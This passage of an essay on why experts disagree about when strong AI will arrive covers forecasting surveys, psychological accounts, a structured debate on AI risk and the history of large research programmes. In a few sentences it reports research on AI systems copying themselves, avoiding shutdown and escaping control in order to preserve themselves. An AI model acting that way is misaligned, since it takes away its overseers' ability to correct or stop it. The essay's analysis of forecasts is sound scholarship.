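This date is later than AI Impacts' 2042, even though the institute's definition is easier to meet in that it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people. But the definition also requires a commercial product and agreement among the panel, which might add some years. The rest of the difference may come from who is on the panel or from the format of the question.

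The institute misinterpreted the answers to an earlier question by treating a predicted share of panelists as a probability. In a report published in November 2025, it described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for AI by the end of 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, and the institute presented this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress.

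Two people could give that answer for different reasons. One might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23 percent of her colleagues to call it rapid. Another might see a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that everyone agrees it was rapid. Only the second person's answer is also her probability of rapid progress. Readers pointed out the mistake, and one, who writes as titotal, published a detailed explanation. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then corrected its report and online summary to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

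The 2026 question about AGI avoids this error because respondents estimate the probability that more than half the panel will agree. They are still forecasting what panelists will say, so anyone who expects the panel to argue about the definition for years should give a later date than they would for AGI itself.

The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon soon looked too low. In the spring of 2026 the institute asked the experts to forecast the longest task that any model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, and their median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. This is only one question, and the panel could underestimate AI on software and still be right about intellectual work as a whole.

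### Doubts about current methods

In the AAAI's 2025 survey, 76 percent of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. People often cite this as evidence that most researchers think strong AI is far off, but the question was about a method, not a date. Someone could expect a new method next year and AGI three years after that. Chollet, for example, doubted that plain LLMs would lead to AGI but still estimated it was about five years away. "Current approaches" is also vague, since a researcher might or might not include models that search through possible answers or write their own programs.

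A small poll by the news site Cybernews suggests that researchers are divided over whether AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4 percent thought a breakthrough was needed, 26.2 percent thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4 percent thought they were enough.

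Of the same 103 people, 22.3 percent said AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years. Together, that is 68 people. Since 54 thought a breakthrough was necessary, at least 19 must have held that view while also saying that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Only 3.9 percent thought AGI was impossible, close to the share in Müller and Bostrom's poll who said the chance would never reach 50 percent.

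These percentages are unreliable estimates of what AI researchers in general think. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Cybernews included people who had only contributed to preprints, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to take part. Cybernews's definition of AGI was also fairly easy to meet, requiring a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, including some the system hadn't trained for. The Forecasting Research Institute required nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation. The same researcher could therefore say that AGI exists by Cybernews's definition and expect it in 2050 by the institute's.

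### Who expects it sooner

The heads of AI companies give much earlier dates than any broad group of researchers. There is less evidence about their staff's views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Both groups expected AI to get better at coding and mathematics and eventually to develop AI on its own. They disagreed about what would happen next, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the size of this disagreement.

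The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to at the venues from which it takes its sample. Its estimate of 2042 may therefore be later than a complete sample would give, but the effect needn't be large. In an invented example, current respondents give HLMI by 2035 an average probability of 30 percent, and company researchers who average 90 percent should make up a tenth of the sample. Including them would raise the average to 36 percent. For someone who believes that company researchers know much more than everyone else, the main problem is that the survey counts every answer equally.

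Differences between regions are much better documented. In the first AI Impacts survey, conducted in 2016 and reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. The 2022 and 2023 surveys also found earlier dates among researchers educated in Asia. Nobody has a well-tested explanation. The two groups publish at the same conferences and can read the same papers, so a difference in knowledge seems unlikely to explain the 44-year gap. The 2016 survey also found that neither seniority nor citation counts predicted a researcher's date.

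Superforecasters were once more sceptical about AGI than experts, but they now expect it sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, they gave AGI about a 21 percent chance by 2050, while a small group of experts gave it 46 percent. By 2026 the superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. They also expected faster progress on METR's tests, with a median forecast of 2028 for a model completing eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success, compared with 2030 among experts.

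The public's answer to that question was 2037. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71 percent of the panel's forecasts. For example, the public's median estimate was that generative AI would assist with 10 percent of American working hours in 2030, while the experts' was 18 percent.

All these comparisons use medians or averages, which hide how much people differ within each group. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (November 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A typical believer and a typical sceptic on the panel may therefore both think it quite possible that the other is right.

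### Information, selection or definitions

Company researchers who expect AGI sooner than academics do may have better information, because they work with models before the public sees them and know which experiments have succeeded. If this explains the gap, they should forecast the next year's results more accurately than academics, and academics should move towards their view once the models are released. The Forecasting Research Institute could test this by collecting sealed forecasts from both groups before each major release. It should also include company employees without access to unreleased models, to separate the effect of inside information from the effect of working at the company.

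The gap could also arise because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company trying to build it. The difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in Armstrong's corrected data may have the same cause. To test this, researchers would have to ask doctoral students when they expect AGI before they choose a job, then ask again a few years later. Selection would explain at least part of the gap if the students who later joined these companies gave earlier dates from the start. If their dates moved only after they joined, something about the work changed their minds, perhaps better information or the influence of colleagues.

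Selection can also distort a survey through who replies. Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't reply. Sarma and colleagues warn that respondents may be unusually optimistic about what AI can achieve. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suggested that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the 2023 survey. If unworried researchers also expect AI to advance slowly, both kinds of selection would make the reported dates too early.

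Most of the groups that AI Impacts compared in its 2023 survey replied at similar rates. This makes an imbalance between regions, for example, less likely, but believers within each region might still have been more willing to reply than sceptics. AI Impacts could check by offering a few hundred randomly chosen non-respondents enough money that most agree to take part. If their predicted dates match those of the original respondents, the low response rate does little to distort the results.

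Definitions are the easiest explanation to test, because survey organisers can assign them at random. A survey could give half the company researchers and half the academics the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, and let the rest use their own. If the gap between the groups is much smaller with the fixed definition, they were partly talking about different things. AI Impacts has already found that changing "every task" to "all occupations" moved the forecast date by 69 years among researchers from the same venues, which is more than the gap between Asia and North America in 2016.

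## Whether temperament explains the disagreement

Two researchers with the same training can read the same papers and still differ by decades about when strong AI will arrive. People on each side often attribute this to their opponents' hopes or fears. That explanation requires evidence that people have these feelings and that the feelings change their forecasts. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim but much less for the second.

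### Fear as a reason for doubt

Turing (1950) gave an early account of this kind. One objection to thinking machines, which he called "heads in the sand", was that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines can't think. He said people seldom put it so openly, but he thought it affected most people who considered the question, because we like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't try to refute the objection because he thought consolation would be more appropriate.

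In the same paper, Turing attributed other doubts to generalising from experience rather than to fear. People see thousands of machines in a lifetime, nearly all of them useful for only one narrow purpose, and naturally conclude that machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. Better machines should change the mind of a sceptic who has generalised from too few examples, but they might only strengthen the resistance of one who is afraid.

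Yoshua Bengio has described something like Turing's objection in himself. He has said that he looked away from the dangers of AI for years, and in a 2023 essay he explained that facing them meant questioning the value of his own work. His account of his own motives could be wrong, but it is better evidence than an opponent's guess. However, he looked away from those dangers while doing as much as almost anyone to advance AI, so his example does little to explain why people doubt that strong AI will arrive.

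Comparing doubts about AI with doubts about climate change comes close to accusing sceptics of denial. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, warns that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, just as scepticism about climate science has delayed action on the climate. Field's point concerns the consequences of being wrong, not sceptics' motives, and Field adds that undue alarm could also do harm. The comparison is weaker for doubts about the arrival of strong AI than for doubts about its danger, because scientists have measured more than a century of warming but nobody has yet observed a strong AI.

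### Lighthill and the robot builders

Sceptics have speculated about believers' motives too. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a critical report that Britain's Science Research Council published in 1973, Lighthill (1972) asked why building robots was so popular. He mentioned a theory that men work so hard in creative fields, including pure science, to make up for being unable to give birth. If that were true, he wrote, building robots might be the ideal compensation.

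His only evidence was that the robots of the time lived in something like a child's world, where they played games, did puzzles, built towers of bricks and recognised pictures in drawing books. He called the theory highly uncertain. He thought a builder's relationship with a robot was "pseudomaternal rather than Pygmalion-like", closer to a mother's love for a child than a sculptor's for his statue, but said he might be quite wrong.

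The toys have simpler explanations. Lighthill himself blamed the restricted worlds of these robots partly on limited computer power, and he acknowledged that builders could reply that robots in their infancy can imitate only a child's abilities. Turing had also proposed educating a machine, and anyone following that plan would start with toys, regardless of their feelings about babies. Proudfoot (2017), in *Child machines*, quotes his suggestion that a machine with good sense organs could learn English through "the normal teaching of a child".

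In his review of the report, McCarthy didn't respond to the speculation. He complained that Lighthill had overlooked the field's own scientific aim, which was to understand how problem solving works in general, whether in brains or machines. Lighthill had sorted AI research by its usefulness to automation and to the study of the nervous system. This scheme left out the field's own aim, which may be why he looked for a hidden one.

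Lighthill's own views can be examined in the same way, with letters and speeches as evidence instead of guesswork. The historian Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, traces Lighthill's criticism of AI to a principle he held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. He once delayed an important paper by sixteen months to rewrite it for aircraft engine designers. His principle would probably have made him critical of robots that stacked coloured blocks, however he felt about thinking machines. It is also a reason that others can dispute, rather than just a mood.

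### Religious hope

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has developed the best-known psychological account of believers. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books about AI. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that human bodies die and limit what people can learn. They expect evolution to produce a world of transcendent machines, which people will join by copying their minds into computers.

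Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, added that both men expect future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them. Most of these writers reject the God of the Bible, but Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest". Fisher and Severini report that he answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists. Thelot (2026) still makes the comparison in *The AI Apocalypse*, finding the same dream of escaping the body in Moravec, Kurzweil and their successors.

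In 2010 Geraci was interested in how such promises influence the public, and he left open whether they would come true. In *Engineering Prophecies* he goes further, arguing that the religious parallel calls the forecasts into question because no apocalyptic vision has come true yet. That would be a good reason to distrust a forecast based only on such a vision. But as Geraci notes, Moravec and Kurzweil also point to real technical achievements, and readers can check their figures for computing power without knowing what the two men hope for. The parallel is also closest for uploading and immortality, and strong AI could arrive without either.

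Surveys allow a rough check on whether religious tradition affects predicted dates. Geraci contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto priests used to perform rituals when factories introduced robots, and where religion has encouraged people to welcome robots without the same apocalyptic story. If hopes inherited from Judaism and Christianity led people to predict earlier dates, researchers educated in the West should expect strong AI sooner than those educated in Asia. But in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers educated in Asia expected it 44 years sooner. This suggests that Geraci's account of a few popular authors won't explain differences among researchers in general. It doesn't refute that account, because Asia is much larger than Japan and the survey didn't measure anyone's religious background.

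### Dating AI within one's own lifetime

A more precise claim, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict a longed-for technology will arrive just before they die. The technology writer Kevin Kelly named it after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had both noticed the habit. If the law held for AI, older forecasters would tend to expect it sooner. Someone of 60 would tend to expect AI in 15 or 20 years, and someone of 25 in about 50.

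Examples on both sides are easy to find. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, expects a computer to pass the Turing test in 2029, when he will be 81. Moravec was born in the same year, but he expects robots with human intellectual abilities in 2040, when he will be 91. In 1950 Turing predicted that computers would do well at his imitation game in about fifty years, when he would have been 88.

Kaj Sotala tested the law on the database of published predictions that he and Armstrong analysed in 2012. For 65 predictions, he either knew the forecaster's age or could tell that the predicted date fell after the forecaster's death. Assuming that people live to 80, he found that 31 of these predictions put AI's arrival within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 put it later. Some people had made several predictions, so he also counted only the earliest from each person. Of these 46 predictions, 19 fell within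 the forecaster's lifetime and 27 after it.

Under the law, predicted dates should cluster just before the forecaster's death, so an even split doesn't settle the matter. *AI timeline predictions*, a post by Armstrong, reports that only 6 of 37 predictions (16 percent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. The predictions ranged from 41 years before expected death to 184 years after it. Seven fell in the last ten years of the forecaster's expected life, and seven in the ten years after. If people were trying to put AI just within their reach, many more predictions should have fallen in the ten years before expected death than in the ten years after.

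Younger forecasters were more likely to expect AI in their lifetimes, but their age can explain this without any psychological difference. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive in twenty years, a 30-year-old would expect to live to see it and a 75-year-old would not.

The law fails as a general explanation of why people give the dates they do, but the test used few predictions and would miss a small effect. Armstrong allowed that people of about fifty might lean very slightly towards dates just inside their lifetimes. The test also assumed a normal lifespan, while some believers expect medicine to extend theirs. The later discovery that Armstrong and Sotala had mislabelled the experts doesn't affect the result, because the test used forecasters' ages, not their expertise.

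### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagreed only because they had heard different arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes such a discussion, held in April and May 2023. It was about the danger of AI rather than when strong AI might arrive. Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

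The institute recruited eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants. The concerned group were all experts in relevant fields. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended them. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts and argued in writing and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

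| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Neither group changed its estimates much, and arguments didn't cause all of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

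The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. The best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. To measure how much a question mattered, the institute compared skeptics and concerned participants in pairs. The median pair were 22.7 percentage points apart and could expect the answer to the METR question to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points, or 5 percent.

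Attributing the other 95 percent to temperament would be a mistake, because the figure is an average over the possible answers, and even a question that could greatly change someone's mind may score low. Suppose a skeptic gives catastrophe a 1 percent chance. She thinks an alarming discovery is 20 percent likely and would raise her estimate to about 3.4 percent, while its absence would lower it to 0.4 percent. The discovery would more than triple her estimate but barely narrow a gap of 20 percentage points. The institute also points out that if a single question could be expected to close most of a large gap, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

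Some of the remaining disagreement came from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought about what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. They also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. But people can learn such assumptions from experience. Superforecasters earn the title by predicting events over months or a few years, and expecting little change usually makes those predictions more accurate.

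The institute didn't measure personality, but it suggested that the skeptics might be more conscientious because they spent longer on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and communicated more by email. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience. The difference in diligence could be a result of how the institute chose the groups, since most of the skeptics had become known for careful forecasting. It may have nothing to do with their doubts about AI.

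Social influence may matter as well. For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks participants would probably take a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence, though conformity could also explain the result.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in a scientific journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Its most useful result for the dispute about arrival is that both groups thought very capable AI was about 90 percent likely by 2100. So people can clearly be sceptical about catastrophe without being sceptical about strong AI. The two groups may still have disagreed about the decade, and they did disagree about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant domain.

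The institute's other work supports the same conclusion. Between 2022 and 2026, its superforecasters went from being more sceptical about AGI than the experts to expecting it sooner. The panels and definitions weren't identical, but temperament is unlikely to explain a shift that large, because the temperament of a group is unlikely to change much in four years.

### Tools and agents

Field asked more people about a wider range of beliefs. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

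The respondents' answers split them into two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off any system that misbehaved, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control and try to preserve itself.

Most of the statements concerned danger, but two had some bearing on arrival. (AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

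| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, while the safety researchers answered differently. Only about ten safety researchers took part, mostly from a single fellowship programme. Selection could easily explain the difference, because someone who thinks AGI is remote has little reason to build a career on studying its dangers. Responses to the statement about distance also depend on both when people expect AGI and how much they think it warrants worry, so two people who both expect it in 2060 could answer in opposite ways.

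Field thinks lack of knowledge partly explains the disagreement about risk. For example, 63 percent of respondents had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", which refers to the idea that AI systems with many different goals would all have reason to seek certain things, such as their own survival. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such ideas. But people who worry about a danger also tend to read about it, so the worry may have come first.

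Wishes and reasons are just as hard to separate. In the survey, people who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the claim that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while those who wanted nobody ever to build it gave 1.8. These ratings fit two explanations. The first group may want AGI and have persuaded themselves that it will be safe, or they may think it will be safe and therefore see no reason to wait.

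### People who changed their minds

Several prominent researchers have shifted their forecasts by decades within a year or two. An adult's temperament changes slowly, so it can't easily explain these shifts.

Geoffrey Hinton has said that whether people are hopeful or gloomy about technology comes down to disposition and mood. Fisher and Severini report that he attributes his own worry about existential risk to being "mildly depressed". His mood may explain why he fears strong AI, but it doesn't explain when he expects it to arrive. In May 2023 he said that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but now guessed 5 to 20 years. He gave an argument that others can assess whatever their own mood. He had come to suspect that digital networks learn in a better way than brains do, partly because many copies of a model can share what each has learned.

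Douglas Hofstadter had strong emotional reasons to remain a sceptic. He had spent his career studying the depth and subtlety of human thought, and he dreaded the idea that a machine might match it by simple means. For decades he believed that machines could in principle equal people, but that this was too far off to worry about. In 2023 he said that LLMs had overturned that belief, and he described the experience as traumatic. Turing's objection predicts that someone in his position would keep doubting, but Hofstadter accepted the conclusion even though he hated it.

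Demis Hassabis began as a believer and has come to expect AGI sooner. In December 2025 he put it five to ten years away, or the end of 2030 at the earliest. By May 2026 he suggested about 2030, and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he has since shortened his estimate to two to three years. Part of the reason was progress in agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. As recently as April he had listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems.

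Hassabis has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, and he has a commercial interest too. Both are reasons to be cautious about his exact dates, but not to assume that he doesn't believe them.

These examples show that evidence can overcome people's initial feelings, but temperament might still affect how much evidence a person needs. LeCun saw the same language models as Hinton and kept his view of them. Famous conversions are also an unfair sample, since researchers who see a new model and keep their views don't make the news. All three men moved towards earlier dates, which excitement after ChatGPT could also have caused. Forecasters who revise their dates in both directions are more convincing. The *AI 2027* forecasters, for example, concluded early in 2026 that progress had been slower than in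 their scenario.

### What a motive can show

A motive can explain why someone might hold a belief without good reasons, but it doesn't show whether good reasons exist. Kurzweil may be right about when strong AI will come even if he wants it so that he can live forever, and a sceptic who can't bear the thought of thinking machines may still be right that they are a century away.

Motives do matter when we have nothing to go on except someone's word. Suppose a person gives strong AI by 2035 a 40 percent chance, and then hears that a well-informed researcher expects it by that date. How far she should move depends on how likely the researcher was to say so in each case:

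- If he had a 90 percent chance of saying it when strong AI really was coming by 2035, and a 60 percent chance when it wasn't, her odds rise from 2:3 to 1:1, and her estimate from 40 to 50 percent.
- If he is such an optimist that he had a 90 percent chance of saying it either way, his opinion tells her nothing, and her estimate stays at 40 percent.

His optimism never gives her a reason to go below 40 percent. People who dismiss a forecast as wishful thinking often go further and treat the wish as evidence that the forecast is false. If the researcher also offers an argument, such as a measured trend, she can assess that separately.

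People on every side often question their opponents' motives. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who divides people who fear AI into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists". They also cite the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace optimism about AI to a political ideology with links to eugenics. Both accusations concern whether AI will be good or bad, and either could be true of many people without changing when strong AI is likely to arrive.

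Explanations based on emotion also fit almost any opinion. Turing thought dread made people doubt that machines could think, while others think dread makes people expect superintelligence. Hope can lead one person to expect a technology soon, and fear of disappointment can lead another to expect it later. If dread can produce both belief and doubt, knowing that someone feels it doesn't tell us which way it pushed them.

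### Separating temperament from information

One study could test several of these explanations together. It would follow a few hundred doctoral students in machine learning from before they chose their jobs, as a test of selection would need to do anyway, and add measures of temperament and a randomised experiment:

1. At the start, every student fills in standard questionnaires on personality, optimism and religious belief. They give probabilities for strong AI by several dates, using one fixed definition, and forecast some test results due within a year.
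2. The researchers choose half the students at random and let them spend a month working with an unreleased model and reading the developer's internal results. The other half wait until the model comes out.
3. Everyone forecasts again after the month, after the release, and once a year from then on.

If the disagreement is due to information, the students with early access should move closer together, and their personalities should predict little about their new dates. If it is due to temperament, the questionnaires should predict dates equally well in both halves, and a month with the model should hardly narrow the spread of dates. A mixed result is more likely, since cheerful and gloomy students might see the same evidence and move in the same direction by different amounts.

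The short-range forecasts would help tell bias from skill. If students who score high on openness expect strong AI sooner and also predict next year's test results more accurately, their openness may be helping them forecast AI progress. If their predictions are consistently too high, openness is probably distorting their judgement.

The study would need to be much larger than the institute's. With 22 people, researchers could reliably detect a link between a trait and a forecast only if the correlation were about 0.57 or higher, which would be extraordinary for a personality trait. A correlation of 0.2 is more plausible, but detecting it would take about 200 people, and the trait would account for only 4 percent of the variation in the dates they forecast.

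## Whether the incentives of large projects explain the disagreement

Incentives are easier to study than temperament, because grants, contracts and share sales leave records. Advanced AI costs billions of dollars to build, and the people who raise the money have to tell funders what they will get and roughly when. Sceptics suspect that some of these fundraisers predict strong AI soon because the prediction helps them raise money. But sceptics also need grants, customers and readers, so believers can raise the same suspicion about them.

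### How a bold promise wins

The explanation from incentives usually goes like this:

1. A funder wants to support important research but can't judge the science. A vivid goal with a date is easier to understand, and easier to defend to voters or shareholders, than a list of open questions.
2. Several teams apply, and the one that promises the most in the shortest time tends to win.
3. The promise becomes a commitment. The team hires and plans around it, and its rivals ask for money to keep up.
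4. If the date passes without the promised result, funders feel misled. They may cut off the whole field, including researchers who never promised anything.

Funders can end up choosing overoptimistic teams even when every team is honest. Suppose ten teams give honest estimates for a project that will really take 30 years, and each team is equally likely to say 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50. The chance that at least one says 10 is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. A funder who always picks the shortest estimate will therefore usually choose one that is 20 years too short, even though the estimates are right on average.

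Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, described in the 1990s how promises turn into requirements once other people accept them. With Mads Borup, Nik Brown and Kornelia Konrad, he later wrote *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), which gave this line of research its name. They argued that expectations attract money and allies and steer researchers towards particular problems, so a forecast can help make itself true. Moore's Law is a standard example, because chip companies planned their investments around it and so helped keep it true. A forecast that serves someone's interests may therefore still be accurate.

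In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough". The engineers who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy had some doubts about them, because they knew how many assumptions the figures relied on. Outsiders, such as people who preferred bombers to missiles, doubted the figures most. The people with the fewest doubts were committed to the missiles and relied on the figures but hadn't produced them. They form the trough on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research.

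If AI follows this pattern, investors and ministers who back AGI should be surer of it than the researchers who build the models. Some people are hard to place in either group. Dario Amodei, for example, runs a company that needs investors, but he also co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws. The trough concerns how sure people are, not which date they choose, so we would look for it by comparing how widely people spread their probabilities across the years.

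### The Human Brain Project

On 22 July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that he could simulate the human brain in a computer within ten years. He said he would send a hologram to talk to the audience if he succeeded, according to *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019). He had been working towards this since 2005. His method was to collect as much detail as possible about brain cells and their connections, put it all into a supercomputer and see what behaviour emerged.

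In 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two long-term programmes meant to boost European industry. *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (Theil 2015) described this as an award of $1.3 billion, but national research agencies and other sponsors were supposed to supply half of the promised €1 billion, according to Prospect's *Why we shouldn't map the brain*. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project received €607 million over its ten years, including €406 million from the EU.

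In the project's first year, four years after his TED talk, Markram was still saying that a cell-by-cell simulation would take a decade.

Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who wasn't involved, doubts that the project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". The incentives explanation predicts this, but it is one person's opinion with hindsight. We would learn more by comparing the winning proposals with the losing ones. At least one losing finalist for the same award, FuturICT, was also ambitious, proposing to simulate the world's social and economic systems. If the contest favoured grand promises, it may have done so before the judging, when researchers decided what to submit.

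In 2014, soon after the project began, Markram and the other two members of its executive committee cut most of its research on cognitive neuroscience, and 18 laboratories left. That July, Zachary Mainen and Alexandre Pouget wrote an open letter attacking the project's management and its science. More than 150 scientists signed it at first, and about 800 eventually did.

Some of the critics had just lost money, and Markram says the dispute was partly about how to divide the funds. But they also had scientific objections that others could assess. Nautilus' *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures* quotes Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, who pointed out that nobody had a complete model of even a nematode worm with 302 neurons. Edvard Moser, a Nobel laureate who signed the letter, objected that a simulation has to start from some hypothesis about how the brain works,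 because without one nobody can say which details matter. For example, a model of a drug's effects might need to include individual molecules that a model of thought could leave out.

The EU responded by setting up a committee of independent specialists to mediate. The committee called for clearer scientific goals and the return of cognitive neuroscience. In February 2015 the project's board replaced the three-person executive with a larger group. Peter Dayan, a committee member and vocal opponent of the project, said of the simulation that "we all think it's a scientifically misguided endeavor". His presence makes the committee look less than neutral, though it didn't recommend closing the project.

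The project's leaders began to describe the simulation as a way to organise the world's data on the brain, and said their critics had misunderstood. Nautilus found this hard to reconcile with the publicity used to promote the project. By June 2015, the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015) was describing the hope that the project would become an information hub for neuroscientists.

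By the time the project ended in September 2023, about 500 scientists had worked on it and published thousands of papers. They had mapped around 200 brain regions in three dimensions and built EBRAINS, an online collection of data and tools for running simulations. They had tested personalised brain models in a trial with 356 epilepsy patients to see whether the models could guide surgery. One detailed model of part of the hippocampus had about 5 million neurons, while a human brain has nearly 100 billion.

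Nobody had simulated a whole brain. A favourable ten-year assessment, *Human Brain Project*, describes a paradigm shift in brain research. Yves Frégnac, a project member and one of its main critics, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." He had earlier blamed the funding system, writing that over-selling had spread to brain science from other fields because people expect big returns from big investments. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* quotes that earlier passage.

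The project fits the explanation well, except that its failure didn't discredit brain research in general. The American and Japanese brain projects carried on, and China started one in 2021. Even in Europe the damage was limited. In March 2023 the Commission turned down a request for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, but it reopened the competition in June.

Big promises don't always fail. Nautilus contrasts the Human Brain Project with the moon landing and the sequencing of the human genome, which took huge engineering efforts but no new physics or molecular biology. Believers who trust scaling think AGI is now mostly an engineering problem too, while LeCun thinks it still needs new ideas, as brain simulation did. Researchers would have to settle that technical question before they could use the history of large projects to predict how the pursuit of AGI will go.

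### Japan's Fifth Generation and America's reply

Two programmes from the 1980s promised intelligent machines more directly.

| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| Dates | 1982–1992 | 1983–1993 |
| Goal | Parallel computers that reason by logic and converse in ordinary language | Machine intelligence, shown in a self-driving vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a system for managing naval battles |
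| Cost | About $400 million | About $1 billion |
| Outcome | Working parallel machines with few users, and no human-like conversation | Advances in chips, speech recognition and vehicle navigation, but no general machine intelligence |

Japan's announcement raised money for AI abroad before the project had produced anything. Even ministers who couldn't judge the plan could see that a rival was spending money on it. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded companies selling expert systems, warned Americans in a 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, that they risked losing the future of computing. DARPA cited the Japanese challenge when it asked Congress for funds, and the British government started its own £350 million computing programme, named after John Alvey.

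Both programmes also show that funders can become sceptics. Japan's ministry eventually gave the project's software away. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician with little faith in AI's grander promises, took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987 and cut its AI budget sharply. He had good reason for doubt, but the cuts affected researchers whether or not they had exaggerated.

### A sceptic with a commission

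Fourteen years before Schwartz's appointment, Britain's Science Research Council published James Lighthill's critical report on AI. McCarthy pointed out in his reply that the council had commissioned the report to help it decide how much AI research to pay for. Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, said he had no previous acquaintance with AI. He worked on the report for 39 days and charged £491.40 in total.

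The council said it had chosen an outsider to get an unbiased opinion, but it had practical reasons to welcome a negative one. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, explains that the main centres of British AI research, Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted money for expensive American computers, and the council seems to have worried about the cost. Agar, working from Lighthill's papers, found that the council had given this apparently independent report "a preliminary steer".

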